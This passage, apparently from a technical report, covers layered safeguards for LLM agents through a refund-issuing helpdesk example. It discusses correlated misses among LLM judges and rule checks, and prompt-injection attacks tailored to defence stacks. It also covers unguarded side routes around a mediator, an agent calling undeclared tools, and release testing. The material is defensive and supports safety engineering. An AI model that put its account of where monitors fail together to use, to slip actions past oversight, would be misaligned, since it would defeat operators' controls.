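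Token use differed more. On short records, repairing only the affected memories used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens in total as re-reading everything. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer total tokens than full re-reading after 2 to 14 uses, but re-reading only the relevant documents used the fewest at every length. The helpdesk agent should therefore look up an order's status, its refundable balance and the current rules each time. Memory is more useful for facts that no other system stores, such as a customer's preference for phone calls.

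## How much protection several layers add

The usual argument for several layers is that their miss rates multiply, which assumes that the layers fail independently. For example, two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful refunds together miss only 1%. If both checks missed exactly the same refunds, the second would add nothing and the combined miss rate would stay at 10%.

### What tests and runtime checks each reduce

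A harmful action reaches a real system only if the agent proposes it and every runtime check misses it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harmful proposal}) \times P(\text{every check misses it} \mid \text{harmful proposal}).$$

Pre-release tests mainly help estimate the first term, how often the agent proposes harmful actions, and repairing the faults they reveal lowers it. To estimate the second term, developers have to give the runtime checks harmful proposals and count how many get past every check. Fault injection can help estimate both terms. For example, an injected timeout may lead the agent to propose a second refund, which then tests the mediator.

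A repair that lowers the first term can raise the second. Suppose that in one month the helpdesk agent would propose 80 refunds above the order's value and 20 to the wrong person. The mediator stops all 80 of the excessive refunds but only 10 of the 20 misdirected ones. Tests reveal the excessive refunds, and the developers repair the agent so that it no longer proposes them:

| Version | Harmful refunds proposed | Share that get through | Harmful refunds paid |
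|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs, no mediator | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Repairs only | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Mediator only | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Repairs and mediator | 20 | 50% | 10 |

With both the repairs and the mediator, the shop pays 10 harmful refunds, the same number as with the mediator alone, because the repairs removed only errors that the mediator already stopped. The repairs alone reduce harm by 80% and the mediator alone by 90%, so treating these reductions as independent would give an estimate of 2 harmful refunds.

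Tests and a mediator are especially likely to overlap in this way if they use the same contracts. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly independent checks used the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code, even when the table was wrong. The developers found the errors by checking the catalogue's documentation. Similarly, the shop should have somebody compare its contracts with the written refund policy.

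### How often two checks miss the same action

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much runtime checks overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions. By label, 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given a warning. The harmful actions included commands that destroy data or expose credentials. Yang gave each action to four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) and to a set of 174 rules that search its text for patterns. Each check could allow the action, warn, block it or escalate it to a person.

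The actions were written as test cases, so the study informs only the second term of the formula. It doesn't measure how often a working agent would propose them. The results for two pairs of checks, counting an escalation as a catch, were:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
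| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The combined miss rate of the rules and the judge was close to the product of their separate miss rates, as expected if their errors were independent. Adding a second judge halved the first judge's misses, but it would have cut them by about nine tenths if the two judges' errors had been independent.

Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. For $k$ checks with individual miss rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and a measured joint miss rate $P_{\text{joint}}$,

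$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}, \qquad g = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}.$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the miss rates, and $n_{\text{mult}}$ is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the measured joint rate. For the two pairs in the table:

$$\text{rules and a judge: } \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.06, \qquad \text{two judges: } \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.1054} \approx 1.32.$$

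The two judges therefore provide about as much protection as one and a third independent layers. A value slightly above 2 means the pair missed fewer actions together than multiplying their miss rates predicts, which could easily be chance.

The measure can be misleading when one check is much weaker than the other. If one check misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses, the weaker check adds no protection, but the formula still gives 1.54, the lowest value possible for those two miss rates. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to each result. For the pairs in the table, it is 1.06 and 1.00.

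Pairs of judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and pairs combining the rules with one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on 431 of the harmful actions, and its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Yang found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much protection it adds to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0% by catching 19 more harmful actions. Every group of three judges had already caught all 19, so the pack added no protection when combined with any of those groups.

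Yang compared possible additions to each group of three judges, counting escalations as misses. Depending on the group, the three judges together failed to stop 19 to 32 of the 560 actions. The rules caught 17 to 28 of these, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, caught two or three that the judges had let through.

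The shop should therefore test a new check on the harmful actions that its existing checks miss. It should also count false alarms, because two checks that each wrongly block 4% of good refunds could together block up to 8%.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review, while the three Claude judges escalated between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of the harmful actions if escalations count as catches, which makes it by far the most accurate judge, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses.

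Yang lists this as one of five conclusions that depend on the counting rule. When escalations counted as misses, the other four also changed:

- GPT-5.5's errors no longer seemed less correlated with the other judges' errors.
- As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 added 13 catches instead of 21.
- The apparent benefit of pairing it with a judge from another company halved.
- In one collection of actions, pairs with the rules beat pairs of judges significantly in all 12 comparisons instead of 6.

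Yang describes all five as reversals, but the last three are changes of degree. They still matter to a developer deciding whether to add a fourth judge. Under the stricter count, all four judges together counted as only 1.65 layers.

Whether to count an escalation as a catch or a miss depends on what happens after it. Most escalations are catches if a helpdesk worker examines every escalated refund before the shop pays it, but most are misses if the queue approves refunds automatically after a day. Yang had no data on human reviewers and recommends reporting both counts.

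### What the stack study leaves open

The rules and judges missed the same cases about as often as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict, but Yang did not establish that their errors are independent. The pair in the table had only seven joint misses, so its true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's test, set in advance, required the data to show that the odds ratio between two checks' errors was between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no association. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, but for three of them the data were so sparse that even an estimate of exactly 1 would have failed. All four pairs passed an easier test, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly related, so Yang rejected that test as too weak.

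The rules also did much worse on unfamiliar actions. They missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the three collections, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of those and patched them after seeing failures in the other. In the third collection, which covered areas such as cloud access and databases, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). The pooled miss rate of 13.4% therefore depends on the mixture of collections, and a team with different tools shouldn't expect to match it. A check that misses half the harmful actions removes only about half of its partner's misses, even if their errors are independent.

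Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. Each check missed more than half, counting escalations as misses. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were about midway between completely overlapping and independent, so the encouraging result on the main data may not hold for harder actions.

The study did not include an adaptive attacker, who would study the checks and look for actions that all of them miss. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three stacks of defences against injected instructions. Standard attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs, while attacks written for each stack succeeded in 8% to 11%. A low joint miss rate on fixed test cases is therefore weak evidence that the layers would stop an adaptive attacker.

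### Why separately built checks fail together

Engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. If two versions are chosen at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

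$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the multiplication rule. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of the helpdesk's harmful refunds are hard to recognise. Each of two checks misses half of the hard ones, at random, and none of the others, so each has an overall miss rate of 5%. Multiplying these rates would predict a joint miss rate of 0.25%. But a quarter of the hard refunds get past both checks, which is 2.5% of all harmful refunds, or ten times the predicted rate.

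*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same effect in 48 versions of a program written by coding agents. On a million test inputs, at least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

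$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If the two refund checks each missed half of a separate 10% of refunds, each would still miss 5% of all refunds, but they would never miss the same one. Different methods can therefore miss fewer of the same inputs than they would if their misses were independent.

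Yang's results fit this theory, since different actions are probably difficult for rules that match text patterns than for models that interpret meaning. But it's unclear from the study how much of the overlap in the judges' misses comes from hard actions and how much from similarities between the models. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

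Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had the same difficulty with seven safeguards for chatbots. No pair of safeguards had clearly more correlated failures than two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. They also compared the whole stack's results with predictions based on its individual layers. Wherever the data were clear enough to tell, attacks succeeded more often than predicted. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%. Such predictions fail partly because an early layer can change the text that later layers read.

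The covariance between the agent's errors and its checks' misses also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the theory to a model that makes an error and a verifier that may miss it. If both the agent and an LLM judge tend to mix up a customer's two similar orders, the judge will be least reliable on the refunds that the agent gets wrong. The judge's average miss rate on a general set of test cases would understate the second term of the harm formula. A check that compares the refund with the order record is less likely to make the same mistake.

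### Layers that cover different failures

A second argument for layers is that each one deals with failures the others can't detect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, memory, tool execution and governance. Chu argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. But many attacks cross layers. For example, an instruction that enters through memory may later produce a refund request, which the mediator may be able to stop.

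When layers cover different failures, their miss rates should not be multiplied. Suppose the shop faces 10 duplicate refunds and 10 misdirected refunds a month. Idempotency keys prevent 9 of the duplicates, and the mediator stops 9 of the misdirected ones. The shop still pays 2 harmful refunds, one of each kind. Multiplying the 20 refunds by both 10% miss rates would give 0.2, which is too low because only one control could have stopped each refund.

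*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to decide where each control belongs. A runtime check suits a clear rule when the necessary facts are available before the action and the harm is hard to undo. Koch's example is a purchasing agent that may order only from approved suppliers. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for such a check and needs careful design, audits and human review. Koch hasn't yet tested the method on deployed agents.

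### An experiment on the whole stack

To find out what contracts, tests and mediation add to one another, researchers would need an ablation, an experiment that compares a system with and without each of its parts. One suitable design would be:

1. **Build eight versions of one agent**, covering every combination of with and without contracts, repairs based on stress tests and fault injection, and a mediator. Without contracts, the testers would judge runs only by the final state, and the mediator would enforce only a list of permitted tools.
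2. **Give every version the same engineering time.** Developers of the versions without special tests would spend that time on ordinary debugging. Several teams should build each version so that one team's skill doesn't decide the result.
3. **Run all versions on new tasks**, under normal conditions, with tool faults, with injected instructions and with attacks adapted to each version.
4. **Judge harm separately from the stack.** People could inspect the final records and messages, because a shared contract can't reveal its own mistakes.
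5. **Count** harmful proposals, harmful actions that took effect, valid tasks completed and escalations.

Counting proposals and completed harms would give both terms of the formula. Comparing the eight versions would show whether the layers' benefits multiply or, as in the refund table, overlap. If one version causes harm in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

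They would also need to define what removing a check means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway from their own research group that sends uncertain inputs to a classifier. Switching the classifier off changed 674 of 25,000 decisions when the gateway allowed those inputs, 135 when it left them unresolved, and 12 when it treated them as malicious.

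The researchers then kept the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant, first "malicious" and then "benign". This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions, all concerning attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than always answering "malicious". None of the 19 layered defences they reviewed had been tested this way. The full experiment could use the same method by running the mediator in every version and fixing its verdict at "allow" in the versions without mediation.

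Experiments on layered protection should include several models, since the same layers can have opposite effects on different models. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates control rooms run by agents, a full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

No published study appears to have tested a full stack of contracts, tests and mediation in this way. The closest is the work of Chen and colleagues, who compared 66 arrangements of 13 runtime defences on AgentDojo tasks, including an agent with no defence:

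| Defences | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful standard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Markers around outside text, and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Four layers that mark text, clean it twice and check actions | 5.0% | 0% |

The four-layer stack stopped every standard attack mainly because the agent could hardly do anything. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures on ordinary tasks to interactions between the defences. In some stacks, for example, a cleaning layer removed information that a later check needed to approve an action. Keeping a record of where the cleaned text came from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no standard attack succeeded. The order of the layers and the information that passes between them can therefore matter more than the number of layers.

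That study didn't vary contracts or pre-release tests. Paduraru and colleagues plan an experiment that would vary the mediation but use contracts and tests to evaluate every version. It could show what mediation adds, but not how much the contracts and tests reduce harm.

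## What developers do, and how the parts fit into a release cycle

Few researchers have tested a whole stack of controls, but open-source code shows which parts developers already build. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub. They searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", added projects from curated lists, and kept those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) in May 2026. Each project also had to use a language model, include a runnable program, and give the model a way to act, such as a shell, file editing or MCP tools. About 46% are coding or software-engineering agents, so the results may not apply to helpdesk agents.

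Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They labeled the ways the agent can act, the safeguards and tests, and the paths by which a model's output could reach something sensitive. They had to cite a file in the project for every label, but the team did not measure how often separate reviewers agreed. The labels show only that a safeguard or test exists, not whether it works, and they don't cover controls that a company runs outside the public code.

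| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of behaviour | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

A project can appear in several rows. Some of the security tests are quite specific, such as browser-use's checks that its agent can't open banned websites and that password fields are removed from the page data. Adversarial tests are rare. Of the projects where the reviewers saw a need for them, 97.8% had none.

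### A guarded route beside an open one

In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent can do similar things in several ways. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, can act through a shell, files, a browser and MCP servers, so a rule on the shell may not cover an MCP server that also runs commands. In 123 projects, the reviewers found that an action checked in interactive use might also be possible through an automatic mode, a setup script or an API.

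Suppose the helpdesk's mediator checks every call to the refund tool, but an overnight script that clears the backlog lets the agent call the payment service directly. If the agent issued a $600 refund on a $60 kettle overnight, the shop would pay it, even though the mediator would have blocked the same refund during the day.

Dai and colleagues consider this uneven coverage the main gap, but their numbers measure it only indirectly. Of the 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval, 106 had sandboxing and 101 had permission rules. These counts include any project that has the control somewhere, even if it leaves an equivalent route open. The evidence for open routes comes from the reviewers' reading of individual projects, such as one where an unauthenticated API route can reach the host computer's shell. Completely missing controls are easier to count. No sandbox was visible in 30.4% of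 the projects that run commands, and no protection for secrets was visible in 36.1% of those that handle credentials.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action or asset it protects instead of to one interface. The shop could put its refund check directly in front of the payment service. It could then add a test that attempts a forbidden refund through every route, including the overnight script, and fails if any attempt succeeds.

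### Agents already in production

Public code doesn't show how companies check deployed agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers about 86 agents in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Only 31 respondents said how they checked outputs. Of their agents, 74% were checked by people, 52% by LLM judges and 42% by rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

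The teams made up for limited testing by restricting the harm their agents' mistakes could cause. Among the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One interviewed team's agent could only write bug reports for engineers and couldn't change the production system. Other teams released their agents to employees first, where errors did less harm and experts were nearby. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken its workflows.

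The interviews are good evidence that these habits are common among teams that deployed an agent, but weaker evidence that the habits caused their success, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and focused on deployed systems. The data are also about a year old, and teams may give newer models more freedom.

### Four current tools

Software companies now offer ready-made versions of several layers:

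| Tool | When it acts | Possible use at the helpdesk |
|---|---|---|
| ASSERT (Microsoft) | Before release | Turn the refund policy into test conversations and score the traces |
| Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) | During a run | Block an email to an outside address |
| OpenShell (NVIDIA) | During a run, through the operating system | Let the agent connect only to approved services |
| AgentTrust (Red Hat) | In an audit | Check whether the agent uses tools outside its declared role |

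Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how a model turns a written requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers can edit. ASSERT then generates test cases and runs the agent on them. An LLM judge scores each trace and names the policy statement and the step behind its verdict.

In an internal study of five behaviours and three models, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a simpler in-house method's tests and produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. ASSERT's judges typically agreed with people on 80% to 90% of cases, while people agreed with one another on about 90%. This is reasonable evidence that ASSERT writes more varied tests, but not that teams who use it release safer agents. Microsoft warns that vague requirements still produce vague tests.

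Microsoft's ***Agent Control Specification*** is a standard way to connect a mediator to an agent. The harness can send a description of the situation to a set of rules at eight points, including before and after every model call and tool call. The rules can allow the action, warn, deny it, escalate it to a person or transform its content. If the check crashes, the verdict is "deny". In an example from Microsoft, one policy file stops an agent from emailing outsiders and works unchanged in two programming languages.

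The rules keep no record between calls, so the harness has to supply facts such as earlier refunds on the order. The same inputs always produce the same verdict, but those inputs may include an LLM judge's score, which can vary. Microsoft publishes endorsements from other companies and tests of consistency between programming languages, but neither measures how many harmful actions the rules stop. The harness also has to call the rules on every route, so adopting the standard would not by itself fix the shop's overnight script.

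Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) recommends using the two tools in a loop, where developers find failures with ASSERT, add controls for them, and run ASSERT again. The second score will be too favourable if developers fitted the controls to the same test cases, so they should set some cases aside.

**OpenShell** runs an agent in a sandbox that limits its file access, network connections and system privileges. According to NVIDIA, it enforces its policy outside the agent's process and denies whatever the policy doesn't permit. The agent receives placeholders instead of real passwords, and OpenShell substitutes the real ones only when the agent contacts an approved service. These restrictions would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but a rule about destinations can't distinguish a correct $60 refund from a wrong $75 one. NVIDIA's overview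 describes the mechanisms but gives no measurements.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes **AgentTrust**, a program that compares an agent's behaviour with the skills it declares to other agents. It sends requests inside the declared role, outside it and just beyond its edge. For example, it might ask a weather agent that reports current conditions how much snow Boston got last winter. An LLM judge scores the replies, and traces show which tools the agent called. The traces can expose an agent that calls an undeclared tool and then politely refuses the request, in which case its whole trust score falls to zero.

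Red Hat reports that violations cluster among the requests just beyond the declared role, but gives no figures. It also acknowledges that the judge and the agent may share weaknesses. AgentTrust doesn't yet block anything, though Red Hat describes runtime enforcement as the next step. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a separate research program of the same name, a mediator that checks shell commands, file operations and other actions before they run.

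### A prompt change on its way to release

Suppose customers complain that the helpdesk agent asks too many questions, so the shop adds a sentence to the agent's prompt: "Resolve simple cases without asking for more details." The agent might now guess which order a customer means, so the developers also add a mediator rule. If a customer has several recent orders, the rule allows the agent to refund only the one the customer identified.

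| Step | What the shop wants to know | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests with a mocked model | Does the harness still handle tool calls correctly? | Established software practice, some case studies |
| Simulated tasks with contract checks | Does the new prompt lead to wrong refunds? | Experiments on contracts and simulators |
| Fault runs | Does the agent still cope with timeouts and false results? | Experiments on fault injection |
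| Past failures | Has an old error returned? | Mostly engineering judgement |
| Limited rollout, with the new rule in shadow mode | What do real emails reveal, and would the rule block good refunds? | Mostly judgement, with interviews showing that teams limit early releases |
| Enforcement of the new rule | Does the rule stop wrong refunds without losing good ones? | Experiments on mediators |
| New tests from incidents | Will the same error be caught next time? | Mostly engineering judgement |

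The experiments support individual steps, while the order of the steps and the effort spent on each are judgement.

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, test an agent's components at BMW and Amazon Web Services with mocked models, which return scripted responses. In the helpdesk, the mock could request a $60 refund and then a reply, and the test would check that the trace contains exactly one payment of $60. These tests cost little to run and are repeatable, and a failure can automatically stop a release. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis of errors in their case studies. However, the scripted responses stay the same whatever the prompt says, so the tests can catch a broken refund tool but not an agent that has started to guess.

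For that, the developers have to run the real model with the old and new prompts on the same simulated emails. In ordinary software, they could often run only the tests that depend on the changed code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects, so a one-sentence edit is a good reason to run the whole suite. The fault runs repeat some of these tasks with timeouts and with updates that report success but never happen.

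The shop also runs a regression suite (a fixed set of past failures and ordinary tasks) on the real model with the new prompt. To keep the suite small, Paduraru and colleagues propose that developers label each stored failure by the first contract it broke, the type of action and the interface involved. Developers then choose the fewest failures that cover every serious contract and add some tasks that normally pass.

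### Counting what a change has broken

Paduraru and colleagues define the regression rate as the share of previously passing tasks that now fail:

$$R_{\text{reg}} = \frac{\text{tasks that passed before and fail now}}{\text{tasks that passed before}}.$$

A task passes if the agent completes it and meets every required contract. Suppose the old prompt passes 180 of 200 tasks. The new prompt passes 171 of those 180 and also 12 of the 20 that used to fail:

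$$R_{\text{reg}} = \frac{180 - 171}{180} = 5\%.$$

Overall success rises from 90% to 91.5%, but nine tasks that used to work now fail. If the new failures include refunds to the wrong person, the 12 repaired tasks don't make up for them. *AgentDevel* (2026) also bases release decisions on changes in individual results, counting tasks that go from pass to fail separately from those that go from fail to pass.

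Some of the nine tasks may have failed by chance. If the agent passes each task 95% of the time, two runs of the same prompt would show a regression rate of about 5%. The developers should run the old prompt twice to measure this normal rate, and repeat the tasks whose results changed.

Developers should also look for a pattern in the failures, since seven failures on emails without an order number would be stronger evidence of a real problem than nine unrelated ones. *CASPER* (2026) supports this approach. It tracks regressions in groups of related cases because single failures are too noisy and an overall average can hide a drop in one group.

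*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for a regression test. That many runs will reveal a badly broken prompt but will usually miss a slightly worse one. With 50 runs of each version, a standard significance test would detect a fall in success from 90% to 80% less than a third of the time.

### Release gates and their thresholds

A release gate is an automatic check that stops a new version if its results are too poor. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested gates by damaging the prompts of two ticket-handling systems. When the researchers removed key safety rules, the share of responses that followed policy fell by 93 and 97 percentage points, and the gates stopped both versions. The gates also stopped a subtler change that lowered policy compliance by only 2 points in one system. That is about one of the 60 test tickets, so a gate this strict could also reject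 harmless changes.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports on the use of an automated self-testing gate for more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The gate blocked a version that cited its sources badly, and no version that passed was later rolled back. This is encouraging, but with so few releases the true rollback rate could still be above 10%.

The helpdesk team has to choose its thresholds before it sees the results. These are invented examples:

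| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong person or above the order's value, in 600 different simulated tasks | None |
| Task success | At most 2 percentage points below the old prompt |
| Regression rate | At most 1 point above the old prompt compared with itself |
| Containment rate for injected faults | At least 90% |
| Good refunds that the new rule would block | At most 1% |
| Wrong refunds during the rollout | One confirmed case stops it |

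Paduraru and colleagues likewise suggest accepting a change only if contract compliance, containment and task success stay within set tolerances, but they let the team choose the values. The right values depend on the cost of an error and on how many runs the shop can afford. Zero wrong refunds in 600 independent tasks puts the true rate below about 0.5%. If the new prompt is as good as the old one, the shop would need about 2,800 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of confirming that the success rate hasn't fallen by more than 2 percentage points. A smaller team could accept a wider margin and rely more on a slow rollout.

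### From shadow mode to enforcement

In shadow mode, the mediator records what a rule would have decided without acting on it. Only the new rule should run this way, while the limits on amount and recipient stay in force. In the first stage of the rollout, the agent could draft refunds for a helpdesk worker to approve, much like the agent in the interviews that only wrote bug reports. Developers can then compare the rule's recorded decisions with the worker's to see whether the rule was right.

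Suppose the workers review 400 drafted refunds and reject 8. The rule would have blocked 6 of the 8 bad refunds, but also 16 of the 392 good ones, or 4.1%, well above the 1% threshold. In 14 of those 16 cases, the customer had several orders and named the broken item clearly but didn't give an order number. The developers change the rule to accept a clear item name, which leaves 2 false alarms (0.5%). Since they changed the rule to fit these refunds, they have to check it again on new ones.

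Shadow mode can't show how the agent would react to being blocked. The agent might ask which order the customer means, or it might keep requesting the same refund. The shop should therefore enforce the rule on a small share of emails before it removes human approval. At 10,000 emails a month, 5% of the traffic for one week is about 115 emails. If none leads to a wrong refund, the true rate could still be about 2.6%. A short rollout can reveal common problems, but the shop has to keep monitoring for rare ones after the full release.

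### Turning an incident into a test

A month later, a customer who bought two kettles writes that "the kettle" is broken, and the agent refunds the wrong one. The new rule allowed the refund because the email named the item. The developers remove the personal data from the trace, rebuild the case in the simulator and specify that the agent should ask which kettle the customer means. When they run the test 20 times on the current version, the agent guesses in 12 runs, which confirms that the test can detect the error.

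They then tighten the rule and the prompt and repeat the test. They also write similar cases, such as two toasters or a kettle bought twice on one order, and keep some of these hidden until the repair is finished. Otherwise the repair might work only for the exact email that caused the incident. In June 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of a feature that turns production traces into test data, but a person still has to decide what the agent should have done.

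The regression suite should also run when the shop has not changed the prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running it after any change to the model, the prompt or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after large updates to the documents themselves. *AgentAssay* uses the example of an unannounced model update to argue for statistical regression tests. A nightly run of a few dozen important tasks could let the helpdesk notice a large drop in performance before its customers do.
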